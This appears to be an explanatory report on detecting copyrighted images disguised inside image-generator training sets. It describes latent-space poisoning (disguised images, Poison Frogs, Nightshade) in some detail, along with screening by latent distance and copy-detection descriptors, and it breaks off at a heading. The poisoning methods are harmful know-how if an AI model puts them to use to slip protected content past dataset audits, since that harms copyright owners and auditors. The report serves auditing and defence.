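# Detecting copyrighted content hidden in training data: feature-similarity screening and decoder-based confirmation

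## How image generators are trained, and why inspecting the images can miss a copy

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from very large collections of captioned images. Many of these images are under copyright, and the copyright owners often want to know whether a model was trained on their work. An auditor has the copyrighted image in question (the protected work) and a training set of many millions of images, and must determine whether the model learned from the work. The obvious method is to search the training set for the work or for something that looks like it.

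That search can find nothing even when the training set contains the work in disguised form. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built training images that look like something else, such as a water bottle, but still lead a generator to reproduce the hidden picture. Their method depends on the fact that many image generators learn only from compressed versions of pictures.

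### Learning from compressed pictures

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to an image and the model has to predict that noise. A model that does this well can start from pure noise, remove a little at a time, and produce a new picture.

Training a generator this way on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the training time for the strongest pixel-based models of the time at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and argued that much of that computation went into detail that people don't perceive. They proposed the latent diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from compressed images instead of from pixels.

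An autoencoder, a network in two halves, does the compression. The encoder turns a photograph of a dog, for example, into a much smaller array of numbers called the latent. The decoder turns the latent back into a nearly identical photograph. Rombach and colleagues train the autoencoder first, on its own, and keep its weights fixed while the diffusion model learns. One autoencoder can serve many generators. Because the weights are fixed, anyone with a copy of the encoder can work out in advance what latent a given picture will produce in training.

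With the autoencoder fixed, training repeats four steps over the whole collection:

1. The encoder turns an image x into its latent, z.
2. The training program picks a random noise level t, draws random noise ε, and mixes it into the latent, which gives z_t.
3. The model receives z_t, the noise level and usually the caption, and outputs a guess at ε.
4. The program measures the squared difference between the guess and the true noise, and adjusts the model's weights to make it smaller.

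Training adjusts the model, ε_θ, to reduce the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖² over all images, noise draws and noise levels. (Lu and colleagues write the formula as if noise were added to the picture before encoding, but the original method adds it to the latent.) The image x enters this expression only through its latent, and these steps don't use the decoder. When someone asks the finished model for a picture, the model starts from random noise in the shape of a latent and removes the noise over many steps. The decoder then turns the result into pixels in a single pass.

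A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 196,608 in total. The encoder in the first Stable Diffusion generation shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each remaining point, so the latent has 32 × 32 × 4, or 4,096 numbers, a 48-fold reduction. Roughly, it reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels from 192 numbers to four. Rombach and colleagues tried shrinking the sides by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32 and found that 4 and 8 gave the best pictures, while 32 lost too much information. *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a family of autoencoders that shrink the sides much further, for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

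Encoding and then decoding an image unavoidably loses some information. The usual measure of this loss is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original image and the decoded one. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the decoded version has 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the average error is about 0.07. The error is small for an ordinary photograph and a good autoencoder, though Rombach and colleagues warned that it can still matter in work that needs pixel-level accuracy.

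Compressing images this much also means that different pictures must share latents. With 8 bits per number, the 256 by 256 image takes up 1,572,864 bits, while its latent takes up only 131,072, even at 32 bits per number. There are far more possible pictures than possible latents, so on average an enormous number of pictures share each latent. Nearly all of those pictures are meaningless static, and an encoder trained on ordinary images will normally give a dog and a bottle clearly different latents, but the design doesn't guarantee this. A disguised image can therefore look unlike a protected work but have nearly the same latent. Since training uses only the latents, the disguised image and the protected work are close to being the same training example.

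### What the usual audit looks for

The best-known public training set is LAION-5B, which the developers of Stable Diffusion drew on. Schuhmann (2022) described it as 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, its datasets are lists of web links with the text attached to each image, so anyone training on them must download the images. An auditor can therefore look for a work by its link, caption or appearance.

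A group of artists called Spawning set up the website haveibeentrained.com in 2022. Users can search public datasets there by web domain, text or image, according to Fernández's *'Have I Been Trained?' Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*. Searching by link fails if someone has reposted the work at another address. Captions are also unreliable, because LAION's text contains many outdated or mistaken copyright notices, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. For example, the notice for one North Korean propaganda poster credits Vox.com, which had only published an article about it.

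Searching by appearance is the strongest of these options, and it often works. The writer of PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022) searched LAION-5B for one of his own published photographs and found a match marked "97% similarity", along with other frames from the same shoot. The search engine uses a network called CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing what it shows, then returns the pictures whose lists are closest to that of the upload. Researchers use the same technique to check whether test images have leaked into training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) treats images as leaked when they are identical or nearly so, and finds them with a nearest-neighbour search.

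In practice, searches cover only some of the training data. The early search tool described in Willison's *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*, which he built with Andy Baio, covered about half a percent of the images used to train the first Stable Diffusion. New collections also appear faster than anyone can index them. In August 2026 a Reddit user copied more than 12 million works from Cara, a site for artists who do not want their work in AI training, and said it cost under ten dollars, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026). He later apologised, deleted the dataset and joined Cara in building a checker called Lantern. The Taiwanese reporter 林 describes the plan in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* (2026). Artists would make a one-way fingerprint of each picture, and Lantern would regularly compare the fingerprints with newly published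 image datasets and send an alert when it found a match. By the start of September Cara had not said which datasets Lantern would cover or how many copies it would catch.

All these tools assume that a copy looks like the original. Someone who plants a disguised image can give it any link and caption, and it looks like a different picture. CLIP is also a different network from the generator's encoder, so two images with nearly the same latent may not be close together in a CLIP search. Lu and colleagues conclude that disguised images easily get past current auditing tools. They infer this from how the images look and how the tools work, and they report no test of their images on such a search engine. The inference is reasonable, but a measured miss rate would be better evidence.

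The gap matters in court because, as Lu and colleagues summarise United States law, a copyright owner must prove that the accused had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Finding the work in the training data is the natural way to prove access, and the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* relied on a search of this kind. A model trained on a disguised copy can still produce similar output, while the disguise hides the evidence of access.

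### What the auditor can get hold of

This report has so far assumed that the auditor can search the training set, but developers of commercial models rarely publish theirs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer might disclose into four levels, from lowest to highest: a written description of the data, a service that reports whether a given item is in the set, access to part of the data, and access to all of it. For an auditor checking a single picture, these levels reduce to three situations.

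An auditor who has the dataset can compare every image with the protected work, by appearance or by latent. Comparing latents also requires the generator's encoder, which Lu and colleagues describe as usually easy to obtain. A service that only answers yes or no to whether the protected work is in the dataset is a poor substitute for this access. Even an honest service will answer no if the dataset contains only a disguised copy, because the disguised image is not the work itself.

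An auditor who has only the model cannot search its training data, and has to judge from the model's behaviour whether the work was in that data, a task called membership inference. Shen and colleagues say this is hard because a model can memorise an item without ever reproducing it on request, and because the same content often appears in several sources. Nor can a generated picture be reliably traced to its sources. Researchers at MIT found that with models trained on large datasets, one can often remove any single image, or every image by one artist, from the training data with little effect on a given output, according to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release of August 2026. The press has called this result "attribution decay", as in Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. Little influence on the output does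 not show that a picture was left out of training, since a developer may well have trained on a picture whose removal would make no noticeable difference.

An auditor without access to the training data has to rely on the developer's own account of it. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. Such a summary may show that the data include copyrighted works, but not whether a particular picture was among them. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly check the summary without the data.

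### A test in two steps, and how to score it

Lu and colleagues proposed a two-step test for an auditor who has the dataset. The auditor first runs the protected work and every training image through the generator's encoder and flags the images whose latents are close to the work's. The auditor then decodes each flagged latent to see what the model would have learned from that image.

Any such test will make mistakes, and two common figures describe how many. One is the false positive rate, the share of innocent items that a detector flags. A detector that flags 20 out of 1,000 images unrelated to the protected work has a false positive rate of 2%. Whether a rate is low enough depends on the size of the collection. On a set the size of LAION-5B, a detector that wrongly flags one innocent image in a million would still produce about 5,850 false suspects.

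The false positive rate depends on where the auditor draws the line between suspicious and harmless, but the other figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), does not. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen disguised image above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two disguised images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The disguised image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Even a high AUC can leave an auditor with a lot of work. At an AUC of 0.99, in a collection of 12 million innocent images like the one from Cara, an average of 120,000 would score higher than a randomly chosen disguised image.

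## Images that look different but have nearly the same latent

A latent can come close to that of a protected work for several reasons, and only some of them involve a hidden picture. Lu and colleagues therefore give an exact definition of a disguised image. It refers to the protected work x_c, the generator's encoder E, and a base image x_b, which is some picture that looks unlike the work, such as a photograph of a water bottle. A disguised image x_d meets two conditions:

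1. It looks like the base image: D₁(x_b, x_d) ≤ γ₁.
2. Its latent is close to that of the protected work: D₂(E(x_c), E(x_d)) ≤ γ₂.

D₁ measures how different two images look. It adds the pixel-by-pixel difference to a penalty for mismatched structure, such as edges and textures, at several scales. D₂ is the feature distance, the straight-line distance between two latents. For example, if the work's latent were (1.0, 2.0) and the suspect's were (1.3, 2.4), the numbers would differ by 0.3 and 0.4, giving a distance of 0.5. The thresholds γ₁ and γ₂ set how much deviation the definition allows. Lu and colleagues chose them by experiment, separately for each kind of hidden content.

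The definition also requires the base image to look different from the work. Otherwise, an exact copy would count as a disguised image, with the work serving as its own base. Lu and colleagues set no threshold for this difference and leave it to visual judgement. The definition applies to one encoder at a time, since two images with nearly the same latent under one encoder may have quite different latents under another.

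### Why an encoder allows this

Disguised images are possible partly because many pictures share each latent. Nearly all of those pictures look like static, though, and a disguised image has to look like a recognizable object, such as a bottle. The other reason is that an encoder weighs pixels differently from the human eye, so some faint patterns change the latent a lot while some obvious differences barely change it.

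Suppose a toy encoder compresses three pixels, a, b and c, into the single number 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.8c. A protected work with brightness values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has the latent 0.58, and a base image with values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has the latent 0.42. Raising the base image's third pixel from 0.5 to 0.7 brings its latent to 0.58 too, although the altered image still looks much like the base image and differs from the work by 0.8 in two of its three pixels.

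Making a real encoder produce a chosen latent is much harder, because thousands of numbers have to match at once, but researchers have known since at least 2016 that it is possible. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes altering an input so that the autoencoder reconstructs a completely different picture, and reports that this is much harder than fooling a classifier. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, tried three attacks on autoencoders, one of which directly minimizes the difference between two latents.

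*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) explains why a generator's latent is harder to shift than a classifier's features. A face recognition network mainly keeps information about identity. A generator's autoencoder has to rebuild the whole picture, so its latent also keeps objects, positions, colours and style, and moving it by a given amount takes a more visible change to the image. In the paper's tests, two tools that protect photographs against face recognition did poorly against image generators, even with highly visible changes. Some pictures therefore probably can't be hidden behind others, as the experiments with disguised images also suggest.

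### An older attack on classifiers

The method of Lu and colleagues comes from data poisoning, which means adding examples to a training set to change what the model does later. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish. Most of the network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer turns the features into a label. To make the classifier mistake one particular fish for a dog, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog until its features nearly matched those of the fish. The photograph was still labeled "dog", so a person checking the data would have seen nothing wrong. Training on it made the final layer assign the label "dog" to features like these, including those of the fish.

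Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target image and a single altered image among about 1,800 training images, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other images was 99.5% before the attack and fell by only 0.2% on average. They point out that the setting favoured the attacker because the final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit all of them.

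The attack was much weaker when training could change every layer of the network. Shafahi and colleagues tried to make a different classifier mistake an airplane for a frog by using one altered picture of a frog. Training adjusted the early layers until the altered frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, and the final layer's boundary between the two classes hardly moved. With about 50 altered images and a further modification, the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time. The one-image attack therefore depends on a feature extractor that stays fixed during training.

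Latent diffusion models meet that condition because their encoder is fixed. Lu and colleagues use the encoder as the feature extractor and the protected work as the target, in place of the fish. A classifier trained on the altered image learns a wrong label for the target, but a latent diffusion model trains on the latent itself, so the altered image in effect trains it on the protected work.

### What models learned from disguised images

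Lu and colleagues ran most of their tests with textual inversion, a tool for personalising an image generator. A user supplies three to five pictures of a subject, and the tool searches for a new "word" (a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the prompt) that makes the generator draw that subject. The generator's weights stay fixed. In these tests the generator was a latent diffusion model with 1.45 billion parameters, trained on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection than LAION-5B. Lu and colleagues gave the tool only disguised images, three or four for each piece of hidden content.

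The easiest content to hide was a symbol, the letter A. The protected images were four photographs of water bottles with the letter added, and the disguised images looked like the plain photographs. Each protected image shared its entire background with its base image, so the disguised image had to hide only the letter. After training on the disguised images, the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the new word produced pictures of the letter A.

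A harder test hid three of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* paintings behind line drawings of houses, and the generator again produced sunflowers. Each drawing lay on top of a blurred copy of the painting it was meant to hide, so the painting's colours remained visible. The disguised images in this test therefore differ less from the protected works than Lu and colleagues' phrase "drastically different" suggests.

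To test style, Lu and colleagues took pictures of the Neckar riverfront in Tübingen, the Faroe Islands and the Taj Mahal, and used software to repaint each in the style of *The Starry Night*. The base images showed the same scenes as watercolours. After training on disguised images that looked like the watercolours, the generator produced images in the style of *The Starry Night*. Results were similar when the visible picture was in the style of Claude Monet, and when the hidden style was the painter Cecily Brown's. They note that copyright generally doesn't cover style, so this test is more relevant to artists' objections than to infringement.

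Lu and colleagues checked whether the visible pictures alone, especially the blurred sunflowers, could have revealed the hidden content by running textual inversion on the base images without any hidden content. It did not recover the sunflowers from the blurred backgrounds, or the letter or the style from the bottle photographs and watercolours. The search also started from a word that matched the visible picture, so the starting word did not hint at the hidden content. The content must therefore have come from the altered latents.

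These results are weaker evidence of how a model would learn an unfamiliar work. Textual inversion leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it can only find an input that produces something the generator can already draw. The generator that Lu and colleagues used was probably trained on many Van Gogh paintings. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) reports 213,000 images in his style in training data drawn from later LAION collections.

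Lu and colleagues therefore also tried DreamBooth, which does change the generator's weights, again using a handful of pictures. They took five images as protected works, one of them of a dog, and trained only on disguised versions. The resulting models reproduced the hidden subjects. But the base images were noisy copies of the protected works, so the test is good evidence that training on a latent teaches the content, but weak evidence that the content was well hidden. They also gave the generator an unrelated prompt, for an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, before and after training on the disguised dog. The six pictures from each version showed no loss of quality, so a developer would have had no obvious sign that something was wrong.

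Both kinds of test used only disguised images for training. The experiment closest to ordinary training mixed them with innocent images. Lu and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They added a red letter A to five other portraits, then made disguised versions in which the letter was no longer visible. They added 20 copies of each disguised image to the photographs, so 100 of the 1,100 training images were disguised. They then trained a model that could already generate such portraits on this mixture and used it to generate 20 new faces, three of which showed the letter.

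Portraits of celebrities don't normally have a red A on them, so the disguised images almost certainly caused it to appear. With 3 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Lu and colleagues report no matching run with the letter in plain view, so we can't tell how much weaker a disguised image's effect is than an open copy's. Verma and colleagues note that earlier research has linked duplicated images to memorisation, so the repetition probably helped too. A developer who removed duplicates before training would have left only five disguised images in the mixture, about one in 200.

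### Where it failed

Lu and colleagues report several failed attempts. With the houses on a plain white background, the generator did not reproduce the *Sunflowers* paintings at all. With a random photograph as the base image, it picked up some of the *Starry Night* style but lost the painting's structure. The two conditions in the definition also conflict. The more closely an image has to resemble its base, the further its latent tends to be from that of the protected work, but relaxing the visual condition too far makes the protected work visible in the image.

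Ordinary processing during training can also weaken a disguised image. Textual inversion flips each picture left to right half of the time, a common way to get more variety from a small set. The hidden letter survived this, but the tool struggled to learn the sunflowers from a flipped image, probably because the match depends on fine pixel patterns and the encoder responds differently when they are mirrored. Lu and colleagues built versions that withstood flipping, so it makes disguising an image harder but isn't a reliable defence.

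Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, later repeated the style experiment with the published code. They hid the Tübingen picture behind increasingly blurred copies of its watercolour version. The generator learned less of the *Starry Night* style as the blur increased, and nothing useful when the blur was heavy. Hiding a different picture in the same style, a glowing moon on a blue sky with a much simpler layout, also failed. They concluded that success depends strongly on the particular pair of pictures. This is a reason not to calculate an average success rate from these experiments, since there are few of them and Lu and colleagues chose the pictures themselves.

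### Which images count as disguised

A cropped copy of a protected painting does not count as a disguised image, because it still looks like part of the painting. Its latent probably isn't close to the original's either. A latent is a grid in which each point mainly describes one small region of the picture, and cropping a painting and enlarging the rest moves almost every detail to a different point. Searching by appearance is therefore a better way to find crops than comparing latents.

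Pictures that artists have altered to protect themselves are a more confusing case. Glaze makes barely visible changes to an artist's work so that its latent moves towards that of a version of the same picture in another style. A generator that trains on the result learns the wrong style for that artist. The technique is close to that of Lu and colleagues, but the roles are reversed, with the artist's work as the visible picture and a variation made by software for the purpose as the hidden one. Such an image is not a disguised copy of the artist's work, because an auditor looking for that work would see it at once, although its latent has moved away from the original's.

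Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a more aggressive tool from the same research group, can alter a photograph of a dog so that its latent resembles that of a cat, while the caption still says "dog". A generator trained on enough of these images produces cats when someone asks for dogs. The tool is meant to deter developers from ignoring artists who have opted out of training. The cat picture whose latent the altered photograph imitates is generic and was made by a generator, so it isn't anyone's protected work. Lu and colleagues stress that Nightshade and disguised images have different purposes. Nightshade needs captions, because it works by breaking the link between a word and its image, whereas a disguised image needs no caption and leads the model to reproduce one particular picture.

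*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a detector that flagged 93.8% of Nightshade images and 50% of Glaze images. Such a detector can show that someone altered a picture, but an auditor can tell whether the alteration hides a protected work only by comparing the picture with that work.

Two paintings in the same style are easier to separate, because a latent records which colours and shapes appear where. Another swirling night sky with a different composition will have a clearly different latent. In the *Starry Night* experiment, the generator learned a style from disguised images, but each of those images matched the latent of one specific picture, such as the repainted Taj Mahal. The generator picked up the style because the three hidden pictures shared it.

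A protected work can also be split across several training images. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) describes an attack in which each image openly shows one element of a protected picture, and a prompt naming all the elements leads the model to reassemble them. None of these images has a latent close to that of the whole work, so none is a disguised image. Lu and colleagues left this kind of splitting for future work.

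The last case is an image whose latent is close to a protected work's by chance. It still counts as a disguised image if it looks different from the work and its latent is within γ₂ of the work's, because the definition doesn't require intent and the image can serve as its own base. The model would also learn the same thing from it as from a deliberately disguised image. A developer could collect disguised images without knowing it, which Lu and colleagues describe as a threat to AI companies as well as to artists.

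If the threshold γ₂ is strict, an ordinary photograph that looks different from the protected work should rarely have nearly the same latent by accident. If the two latents were almost identical, the decoder would turn the photograph's latent into something close to the work. Since the decoder also reconstructs ordinary photographs well, the photograph would have to look like the work too. Any exception must be an image that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which is unusual for an ordinary photograph. With a looser threshold the argument weakens, and pictures that share only broad colours and layout with the work may also match. Lu and colleagues allow for chance matches, which is why their test decodes each suspect after the search.

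### How far the results extend

All the experiments are small, and Lu and colleagues judged the generated images by eye. They used stand-ins for protected works, which doesn't matter much for the technical question because an encoder processes a copyrighted picture like any other. A more important limitation is that the generators all come from one family of latent diffusion models, and Lu and colleagues report no test of whether an image built for one encoder still works with a very different one.

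It is also unknown how many disguised images it would take to affect a model that trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, which Lu and colleagues name as an open question. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as Verma and colleagues' estimate of how many images of a person's face or an art style must be in the training data before Stable Diffusion models can imitate it. They compared hundreds of faces and styles that appear more or less often in the data and found that imitation begins at roughly 200 to 600 images. Those images were not disguised, and most were different pictures of the same subject, while a disguised image hides one specific picture.

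The Nightshade results suggest somewhat lower numbers. Shan and colleagues tested one model trained from scratch on one million images and three existing models updated with 100,000 new images. About 100 altered images were enough to make these models draw the wrong object for a chosen word. The number needed rose in proportion to the amount of clean data about that word, averaging about 2% of that data. Making a model reproduce a particular painting may take more, because Nightshade only has to redirect a word to something the model can already draw well, such as a typical cat.

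A disguised image also probably won't make a visible difference in a very large dataset unless it appears many times. The MIT researchers found that removing any one image often changes little at that scale, according to WebWire.

Independent confirmation is also missing. The repeat of the style experiment by Xu and colleagues is the only published one known, and its eight authors include all five members of the original team. As of early December 2026, no one was known to have found a disguised copy of a protected work in a real training set. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because the usual searches would miss such a copy.

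## Screening a dataset by feature similarity

An auditor who has the training set can search it for disguised images by comparing latents instead of pictures. Lu and colleagues made this search the first step of their test. In practice the auditor does four things:

1. Prepare the protected work and every training image the way the trainer did, with the same size, cropping and pixel scale.
2. Run the work x_c and each training image x through the generator's encoder E to get their latents.
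3. Compute the feature distance (the straight-line distance) between each image's latent and the work's: d(x) = ‖E(x_c) − E(x)‖₂.
4. Keep every image with d(x) ≤ γ₂ as a suspect, where γ₂ is the chosen threshold.

The preparation matters because a disguised image matches the work only through fine pixel patterns. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so an image that matches at the size used in training may not match at another, and an auditor who uses the wrong size could find nothing even with the right dataset and encoder. If the trainer mirrored images at random, the model learned from both versions, so the auditor should encode both.

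Encoding the dataset takes nearly all the computing time. An auditor who saves the latents can check further works with little computation, since each new work needs only one encoding and one distance calculation per stored latent.

### Choosing the threshold

Lu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 for the letter A, 0.26 for the *Sunflowers* paintings and 0.33 for the *Starry Night* style, with distances normalised to a scale of 0 to 1. They suggest these values as reference points for auditors, because the generator reproduced the hidden content after training on images that close to the work. Training on images slightly further away might also have some effect. Lu and colleagues did not report the distance at which the effect disappears, so the thresholds don't separate harmful images from harmless ones.

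The three numbers also can't be copied into another audit, because the paper doesn't give the normalisation formula and an auditor would first have to work out their scale. The unnormalised distance depends on the image size. Suppose two latents from the original Stable Diffusion encoder differ by 0.1 at every position. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the latent has 4,096 numbers and the distance is 6.4. For images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, it has 65,536 numbers and the distance is 25.6.

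Scale also changes with the encoder. *minit2i_dcae*, a collection of 6.8 million precomputed latents on Hugging Face, comes from a deep-compression autoencoder that turns a 512 by 512 image into 8,192 numbers, compared with 16,384 for the original Stable Diffusion encoder. The publisher also multiplied all the latents by 0.41407, which brings the typical number close to 1 in size. If an auditor encoded the protected work without this factor, its latent would be about 2.4 times too large, and even an exact copy in the collection would appear far from it.

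The right threshold probably depends on the work too. A small logo on a white background should share most of its latent with any other small object on white, while a crowded painting should have few close neighbours. A sensible way to set the threshold is to measure the distance from the work to many images that were certainly not derived from it, and choose a value well below the smallest distance.

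### What the search found

Lu and colleagues tested the search on the disguised images from their own experiments, four for the letter and three each for the paintings and the style. They mixed these with the base images, and separately with 100 random photographs from Imagenette, a small collection of pictures of everyday objects. The search separated the disguised images from the innocent ones with an AUC of 1 and no false positives for any kind of content. They concluded that this test did not require the second step, decoding the suspects.

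Lu and colleagues built the disguised images to fall within the thresholds, so a search using the same thresholds was bound to find them. The more informative result is that no innocent image fell within the thresholds. This was a fair test, at least for the *Sunflowers*, because the base images already shared the paintings' colours. But with no false positives among only 100 photographs, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be far too high for a dataset of many millions of images.

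The test also gave the auditor more than a copyright owner would usually have. For the letter, the search compared each suspect with the exact "protected work", a photograph of a particular bottle with the letter added. A company looking for its logo would have the logo, but not the picture someone had put it into before hiding it. For the style, the search used the repainted Taj Mahal and the other repainted scenes, while a painter would have only their own paintings. The *Sunflowers* test is the closest to a real audit because the hidden pictures were the paintings themselves, but it had only three disguised images.

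### Copies that the latent search misses

The same search is a poor way to find copies with ordinary alterations. Mirroring or cropping a painting moves its details to other positions in the latent, so the search compares, for example, a flower with empty background. A strong colour change leaves the details in place but changes the latent's values.

Copies that keep their layout may still be detectable. *TReFT* (2025), a paper on image-to-image translation, used the Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder to compare the latents of 3,582 images with those of edited versions. The two latents in a pair pointed in nearly the same direction. The pairs came from InstructPix2Pix, a dataset of pictures that software edited from written instructions, usually without rearranging them. An auditor could therefore detect some recolourings and local edits by comparing the directions of latents instead of the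 distances between them, but this wouldn't help with mirrored or cropped copies.

### A descriptor trained on altered copies

Photo-sharing platforms have a similar problem, because users may repost a removed image with a new crop or an added caption, and the platform needs to recognise it. The usual tool is a copy-detection descriptor, a short list of numbers from a network trained to give altered copies of an image nearly the same list. One of the best known is SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) at Meta AI introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*.

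SSCD learns without human labels. In each round, the training program takes 4,096 photographs and makes two altered copies of each, using random crops, mirroring, colour changes and heavy blur. In the full version, it sometimes also rotates a copy, compresses it, adds text or emoji, or mixes in part of another image. The network turns each of the 8,192 copies into a descriptor, a vector of 512 numbers scaled to length 1.

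The program compares descriptors by cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this means multiplying them position by position and adding the products. The result is 1 for identical descriptors and 0 for descriptors at right angles. For an altered copy i whose partner from the same photograph is j, the training program tries to reduce

−log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ exp(s_ik / τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant that Pizzi and colleagues set to 0.05, and the sum runs over every other copy k in the round. The value is small when the partner is much more similar to i than everything else is. The network can achieve this only by ignoring whatever the edits changed, such as position and colour.

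A second term in the training loss pushes unrelated images apart. For each descriptor, the program finds the nearest descriptor from a different photograph and adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the distance between them. The penalty is zero at a distance of 1 and about 2.3 at 0.1, so it acts mainly on images that are close together. This spreads the descriptors evenly, so a given similarity means roughly the same thing for different images. It also made the network worse at classifying images, because a classifier benefits from putting all dogs close together, while a copy detector has to keep photographs of different dogs apart.

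Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on DISC2021, a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 queries. Of the queries, 10,000 are altered copies of a reference image and the rest match nothing. The score is micro average precision (µAP), which is computed from a single ranking of the proposed matches for all queries (Kim, Woo and Nang, 2024, *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection*). Suppose there are two true copies, and the ranking puts them first and third with a false match between them. Precision is 1 at the first true copy and 2/3 at the second, so the score is the average, about 0.83. Confident matches for queries without a copy lower the score, so µAP suits an audit, where most images match nothing.

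SSCD scored 61.5%, against 13.1% for SimCLR, the general-purpose method it builds on. Much of the gain came from the term that spreads the descriptors, which raised the score from 33.0% to 50.4% when nothing else changed. Pizzi and colleagues then raised SSCD's score to 72.5% by subtracting a query's average similarity to its closest neighbours in a background collection. With this correction, a similarity of 0.7 counts for less if the query also scores 0.6 against unrelated pictures than if it scores 0.3. The same correction might help with latent distances, where some works also have many close neighbours, but Lu and colleagues did not try it.

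SSCD's developers recommend treating two images as copies when their cosine similarity is at least 0.75. For descriptors of length 1, this is the same as a straight-line distance of at most about 0.7. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) report in *MONET* that precision on the benchmark was 90% at this threshold, meaning that nine out of ten pairs that met it were real copies. Precision doesn't measure how many copies the threshold misses, and it depends on how common copies are in the collection. For example, if a dataset contains no copies of an artist's painting, every match to that painting is false.

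### How copy detectors handle difficult edits

Meta funded a competition on the same data, the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, which drew about 200 participants. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022) analysed the best entries in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*. Software had made about 60% of the altered copies, usually by applying two to six edits in a row, and human editors had made the rest. The hardest edits placed the original on top of an unrelated picture or cropped most of it away. Each further edit did more damage than the one before, because the image was already harder to recognise.

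One of the best entries found the original in half of the cases where only 6 to 12% of its area remained. It used up to 33 networks, compared many regions of each image separately, and needed about 900 gigabytes of memory for a million reference images. At that rate, a hundred million images would need more than 90 terabytes. Entries that used a single short descriptor per image needed about one gigabyte for a million images, so large systems usually search with short descriptors first and compare only the most promising pairs in detail.

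Detectors have improved since then. Lu (2025), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, reports 72.6% on the same benchmark for a descriptor and 88.7% for a method that compares images in pairs. (This is a different Lu from the one who led the disguise experiments.)

In the challenge, the most common high-confidence mistakes were matches between photographs of the same object or face taken from slightly different angles. Pizzi and colleagues report the same problem with landmarks, so an auditor who finds a match for a photograph of the Taj Mahal may have found another tourist's photograph of it. Pizzi and colleagues also found that SSCD is unreliable on images that contain only text and often misses a copy that fills only a small part of a collage.

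### Copy detectors and disguised images

A copy detector such as SSCD should respond only to the visible picture in a disguised image because, like CLIP, it is a different network from the generator's encoder. SSCD is also trained on heavily blurred copies, which should make it less sensitive to fine patterns, as Pizzi and colleagues suggest for the noise in ordinary copies. If so, a painting hidden behind a photograph of a bottle gets a descriptor similar to those of other bottle photographs, and a search for the painting won't find it.

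The challenge provides some indirect evidence because its organisers included adversarial edits, which are pixel changes calculated to confuse one chosen network. Papakipos and colleagues found that such an edit works only on the network it was made for, and that these edits did little harm overall compared with crops and overlays. However, one entry scored 0.42 on edits aimed at a network called DINO, but between about 0.65 and 0.69 on edits aimed at five ordinary classifiers. The hidden content may therefore sometimes affect a detector that resembles the generator's encoder closely enough.

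No one is known to have run a copy detector on disguised images, so the claim remains an inference. The published disguised images wouldn't test it cleanly. The *Sunflowers* disguises contain a blurred copy of the painting under a line drawing, and SSCD is trained to match blurred copies and ignore things drawn on top, so it might well find them. In the letter A example, the work and the disguised image show the same bottle, so SSCD would probably match them, but it would match the innocent photograph of the bottle just as well. A good test would need disguised images whose visible picture has nothing in common with the work.

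### An example with both searches

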